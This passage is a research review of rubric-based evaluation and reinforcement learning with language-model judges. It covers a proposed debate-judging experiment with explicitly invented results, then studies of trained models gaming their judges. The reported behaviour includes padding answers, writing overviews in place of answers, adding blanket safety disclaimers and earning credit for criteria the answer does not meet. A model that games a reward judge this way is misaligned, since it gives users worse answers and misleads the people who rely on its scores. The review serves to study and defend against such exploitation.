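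Evidence from ordinary chatbot answers suggests that a rubric could make judges more consistent. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Judges that wrote a rubric for each question and used it throughout contradicted themselves 16.1% less often when the researchers swapped the order of two answers. This result does not show whether rubrics improve accuracy.

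An experiment to fill the gap could build on Liu and colleagues' design. Researchers would choose questions whose answers they know and the judges do not, then write a plain and a polished version of each side's speeches. Independent readers would check that both versions contain the same claims, evidence and replies. Each judge would see one debate in which only one side, either the correct or the wrong one, used its polished version.

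The researchers would randomly assign judges to one of three methods. The first group would give a holistic verdict with minimal instructions, and the second would give one after reading the full list of criteria. The third would score each criterion, and a program would combine the scores using a rule fixed in advance. The researchers would use the second group to measure how much of any benefit came from the more detailed guidance alone.

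For each method, the researchers would calculate two figures from the judges' accuracy:

average accuracy = (accuracy when the correct side is polished + accuracy when the wrong side is polished) / 2

sway = (accuracy when the correct side is polished − accuracy when the wrong side is polished) / 2

The invented results below show why both are necessary.

| Method | Accuracy, correct side polished | Accuracy, wrong side polished | Average accuracy | Sway |
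|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic verdict | 80% | 50% | 65% | 15 points |
| Rubric A | 90% | 60% | 75% | 15 points |
| Rubric B | 72% | 58% | 65% | 7 points |

Rubric A makes judges more accurate but leaves them just as susceptible to polish. Rubric B roughly halves the effect of polish on their verdicts without making them more accurate overall. A study that reported only average accuracy would recommend rubric A and find no benefit in rubric B, even though rubric B reduces what debaters gain from polish.

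The criterion scores would also show which criteria any remaining sway affected. If polish raised the marks for clarity but not for evidence, changing the weights might be enough. If it raised the marks for evidence as well, the judges would need a better way to check the evidence. The researchers could also have experienced debate judges rate the same debates, and report agreement with them separately from accuracy.

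If the holistic verdict had a sway of 8.6 points, as in Liu and colleagues' study, and the rubric halved it, the experiment would need roughly 2,600 human judges per method, each reading one debate, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This estimate is based on the width of that study's confidence interval. The experiment would also need many more than four stories, or the result might depend on peculiarities of the stories chosen. Language-model judges could supply that many verdicts cheaply, but Carro and colleagues' 2026 results suggest that they may not respond to debates as people do.

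## What happens when writers are trained to satisfy the rubric

Most writers in the experiments described so far had no chance to learn what the judge would reward. In rubric-based training, a form of reinforcement learning, a model's reward is its score on a rubric applied by a language-model judge. After thousands of scored answers, the model may have learned to write better, or it may have learned only what this judge rewards.

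### From a score to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues trained models in five steps:

1. A language model reads a question and a reference answer, then writes a rubric for that question, with seven or eight items on average.
2. The model in training writes 16 answers to the question.
3. A judge, GPT-4o-mini, uses the rubric to score each answer.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.
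5. The program adjusts the model so that answers with above-average scores become more likely and the others less likely.

Only score differences within a group of answers matter, so a judge that overscores every answer equally does no harm. If it overscores only some answers, the model learns to write more like them.

Suppose one ordinary answer in twenty contains a phrase that earns undeserved credit. The judge would make this mistake on only 5% of ordinary answers, and a test of its accuracy might raise no concern. But a group of 16 answers has a 56% chance of including the phrase at least once, and training makes the phrase more common each time it earns a higher score. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate on answers from a model trained on its scores.

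### Gains over an overall score

Rubric-based training can improve results substantially. Gunjal and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions. Compared with a plain holistic score out of ten, their best rubric reward produced relative gains of up to 31% on the medical test HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The second gain is smaller but more reassuring, because GPQA-Diamond is graded against known answers rather than a rubric.

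These gains came from the version in which the judge read the rubric but gave a holistic score, so they are better evidence for writing down what a good answer needs than for scoring each criterion separately.

The reference answers also helped. In a further test on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, the model scored 23.9% after training with a plain holistic score. It scored 31.7% when the judge used in training saw a reference answer, 32.0% when that judge saw a rubric written without one, and 35.9% when the rubric was based on a reference answer. A debate judge usually has no reference answer, so the 32.0% result is more relevant there.

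Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, made a closer comparison between a checklist and a holistic score. They wrote checklists for 130,000 instructions from real users. A judge scored two answers to each instruction item by item, and a program also checked any item that code could test. They trained a model to prefer the answer with the higher weighted total. For comparison, the same judge gave each answer one overall score, and so did Skywork, a specialised reward model.

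| Reward | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Overall score from the judge | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| Checklist | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

The first two benchmarks test whether a model follows detailed instructions, and the other two measure how often a judge prefers its answers to a baseline model's. The checklist improved the model on all four and on a fifth, IFEval, while the overall score made it worse on all five. Skywork did better than the checklist on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval. Its lead on AlpacaEval shrank from 8.6 points to 4.4 after a correction for length, so some of that lead was associated with longer answers.

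Viswanathan and colleagues also saw a sign of exploitation in their first experiments, when the trained model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer. An overview can touch on every item in a checklist without doing what the user asked.

### Credit for criteria the answer does not meet

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways a rising rubric score can mislead. The judge may credit an answer with meeting a criterion it does not meet, or the answer may meet the criteria but be worse in ways the rubric leaves out.

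To measure the judge's errors, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers with the same rubrics, but its grades did not affect training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit and calculated the share, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

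| Judge used in training | Rejected share, medicine | Rejected share, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Stayed at 15–21% | Stayed at 19–28% |

In medicine, the rise was about as large when the researchers trained models two and four times the size.

The 65% applies only to newly credited criteria, not to everything the judge had credited. It could also rise without the model exploiting the judge more, because undeserved credit becomes a larger share of new credit once the model runs out of real improvements to make. But the model trained with the weak judge did get worse late in training. Its HealthBench score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, still above where it started, while the training judge's scores kept rising. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.6%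 on HealthBench.

The difference between the two judges was much less obvious on ordinary answers. Mahmoud and colleagues compared both judges with medical experts on answers by older GPT-4 models. Agreement was 76.3 for the weak judge and 80.2 for the strong judge, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Yet in training, the whole panel rejected about seven times as much credit from the weak judge as from the strong one.

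The researchers sorted 53,447 cases of undeserved credit into three kinds. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to warn that a drug can damage the liver and to recommend a blood test:

- In 36.0% of cases, the judge accepted part of a requirement as the whole. It might credit an answer that gives the warning but never mentions a test.
- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. It might read "monitor the patient" as a recommendation for a blood test.
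- In 29.4%, it accepted something related but different. It might credit a general discussion of the drug's side effects.

The proportions were nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors reflect general limits on checking text against a rubric, not weaknesses specific to one model. Language models also sorted the errors, so the exact proportions are less certain than the overall pattern.

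### Higher scores for worse answers

A more accurate judge cannot penalise a fault that the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The table shows the average scores from the comparison without the rubrics.

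| Quality, scored from 1 to 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The researchers call this comparison "rubric-free", which is slightly misleading because the judges scored five general qualities before giving an overall score. They did not have a list of what the answer to each particular question should contain. They were also instructed to rank a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. That is reasonable for medical advice, but it favours the original model and may have increased the 78.4%.

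After training, the model's answers were nearly three times as long, averaging 5,778 characters, up from 2,086. They also made more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues followed the same questions through training and found that the number of false claims tended to rise with the rubric score, but the proportion of claims that were false did not. The model seems to have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more.

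The researchers suspect the balance of the rubrics was responsible. They classified 12,956 criteria as presence-based, which reward an answer for containing something, or absence-based, which require it to be free of something, such as errors. Presence-based criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to almost any answer.

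This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a second model on more balanced rubrics, and they trained only once with each combination of subject and judge. Their reference judges are also language models, which may share mistakes with one another and with the judges used in training.

Repeating the comparison on HealthBench does not settle the matter either. HealthBench's rubrics are more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence-based items, and the trained model's overall score fell by 0.24 points instead of 1.02. But the same model was tested, trained on the same unbalanced rubrics, so HealthBench's balance could not have changed how it wrote.

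### Stronger judges and earlier stopping

Using a stronger judge reduces both problems. In Mahmoud and colleagues' comparisons without a rubric, training with the weak judge lowered overall quality by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, the losses were 0.95 and 0.31. But stronger judges cost more, and training requires a score for every answer.

A developer can also stop training before the answers get worse, but the training judge's rising scores do not show when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no other judge. They show the model the rubric, have it write answers, then measure how much less likely it would be to write those answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's scores peaked. The method treats satisfying the rubric as the goal, so it would not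 detect a model that satisfies the rubric with worse answers.

### Changing the criteria at every step

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes exploiting a rubric as overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of one test instead of the skill the test is meant to measure. If that is right, changing the test should help.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried this by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. During training, GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers to a question on the same remaining criteria, so their scores were still comparable. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, measured progress on questions from other sources, using those questions' full rubrics. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for an 8-billion-parameter model, where "late" is the average over steps 400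 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science, but it mostly slowed the decline. The science model still lost 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, although a developer would need a way to tell when to stop.

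Dropping 60% of the criteria in medicine gave a slightly worse late score than dropping none, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover the qualities of a good answer. Another method, which gives more weight to the criteria that best distinguish a group's answers, did even worse, at 27.0. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this method puts more pressure on the criteria the model is learning to exploit.

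Dropout works less well when a rubric repeats criteria. If two items reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only a quarter of the time. Removing similar items as a group further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size. None of these methods adds a missing criterion, and the stronger judge also graded with rubrics. The study therefore does not show whether dropout prevents the loss of quality that Mahmoud and colleagues found in judgments made without rubrics.

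### Programs and hidden answers

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* reduces the judge's freedom to give undeserved credit when grading responses to questions about images. Where a criterion has a definite answer, such as a number or a time, a language model only copies the value from the response, and a program compares it with the correct one. The model has access to neither the correct value nor the image, so it cannot copy or work out an answer that the response never gave.

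The researchers tested these safeguards on ordinary answers and on 1,000 deliberately faulty ones. The table shows how often the scoring system wrongly gave credit to three kinds of faulty answer.

| Scoring method | No final answer | Wrong but plausible | Written to fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All safeguards | 11.5% | 5.6% | 18.0% |
| No program checks | 15.1% | 7.1% | 21.2% |
| Correct values visible | 15.7% | 7.5% | 22.4% |
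| Image visible | 14.1% | 6.6% | 18.7% |

On ordinary answers, every method was between 94.6% and 95.3% accurate, so a test on those alone would have shown almost no benefit from the safeguards. The improvements on faulty answers were modest, and answers written to fool the scorer still earned undeserved credit 18% of the time.

Training with the full method also raised average scores on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points more than training on the correctness of the final answer alone. That comparison does not isolate the effect of the safeguards, because only the full method scored several criteria per question. Chen and colleagues cite similar evidence from a study in which combining rewards from program checks, for questions with definite answers, and rubrics, for open-ended questions, worked better than using either alone.

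Programs check only what someone has expressed in code. Viswanathan and colleagues give the example of a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. A program that tested whether the answer was in Spanish gave full marks to a garbled mixture of languages, while the judge using the checklist gave it zero. On FollowBench, combining programs with a judge worked better than using either alone when the researchers started from a model that could already follow instructions, but the judge worked better without the programs when they started from a less finished version.

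### Attacking the rubric before training

A developer can also look for gaps in a rubric before a model exploits them. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have one language model write an answer that passes every item but has a serious defect. For example, an answer that names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia could pass a rubric that checks only the city. A second model confirms the defect, and a third revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now fails and a reviewer finds that the rubric still includes the other valid criteria. The process runs for up to seven rounds.

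On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics favoured the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the question and 74.0% for the best rival method. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than before, so the improvement came from better items. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing an actual bad answer.

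The researchers then trained three models using rubrics from several methods. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every one that corrected for length or style. Yang, Zhang and colleagues call this indirect evidence that the method reduces exploitation, because they did not track whether quality eventually fell during training. The repairs also depend on a language model detecting each defect. In the debate over whether 2,021 is prime, side A's case would pass a rubric that checks only the calculations, and the rubric would keep that gap unless the second model detected that A had stopped too early.

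### Criteria for what should be absent

If rubrics give too much credit for what an answer contains, a natural response is to add criteria for what it should leave out. After their model began writing overviews, Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, without excessive or off-topic information. They did not measure how much the item helped.

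Gunjal and colleagues tested the effect of removing "pitfall" items, which describe mistakes to avoid, from their rubrics. The HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%, so the items showed no benefit. The researchers suggest that a language model finds useful pitfalls hard to write because it has to predict how another model will go wrong. HealthBench may also be poorly suited to detecting a benefit, because it mostly rewards what an answer contains.

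Items that reward the absence of faults also depend on a judge that can find those faults. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical test, the share of factual-accuracy items that the answers met rose slightly during training, from 36.2% to 39.1%, even though the same panel scored factual correctness lower when it judged without the rubric. Giving such items more weight might therefore do little. A model can also satisfy them by writing less, so a rubric still needs items that reward substance.

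### When an opponent can reply

None of these experiments trained debaters or let anyone reply to the answers. In a debate, an opponent could point out some of the faults that absence-based criteria are bad at catching, because the opponent can read the speech, while a rubric writer has to predict its faults in advance. If training led debaters to make more claims, as it did with the medical model, the opponent would also have more false claims to attack.

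Whether debaters learn to do this depends on the reward. If each side's reward is its own rubric score, exposing an opponent's error helps a debater only if a criterion gives credit for it. If the reward is for winning, lowering the other side's score helps as much as raising one's own, but padding may still work better. Suppose a debater gains a mark for each relevant point and loses one for each error the opponent exposes. A debater who can make five weak points in the space an opponent needs to refute one will gain by padding. If both sides learn to pad equally, neither gains an advantage, but the judge has more to read and may miss the argument that matters.

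The three kinds of judge error could easily occur in debates too. A criterion might require each side to answer its opponent's main objection and explain why it fails. If A replied to B's factors only by saying that all thirteen of its own divisions were correct, a careless judge might count that as an answer. B could point out that A had not dealt with 43 × 47, provided B had another turn.

Program checks should also work for quotations and arithmetic, and adversarial repair should also work for rubrics on questions whose answers the developer knows. To test whether having an opponent makes debaters slower to exploit a rubric, researchers could train debaters on such questions and measure at regular intervals how often the judge picks the correct side. If the judge's accuracy fell while the debaters' rubric scores kept rising, that would mean the opponents were not exposing enough of what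 the rubric missed.
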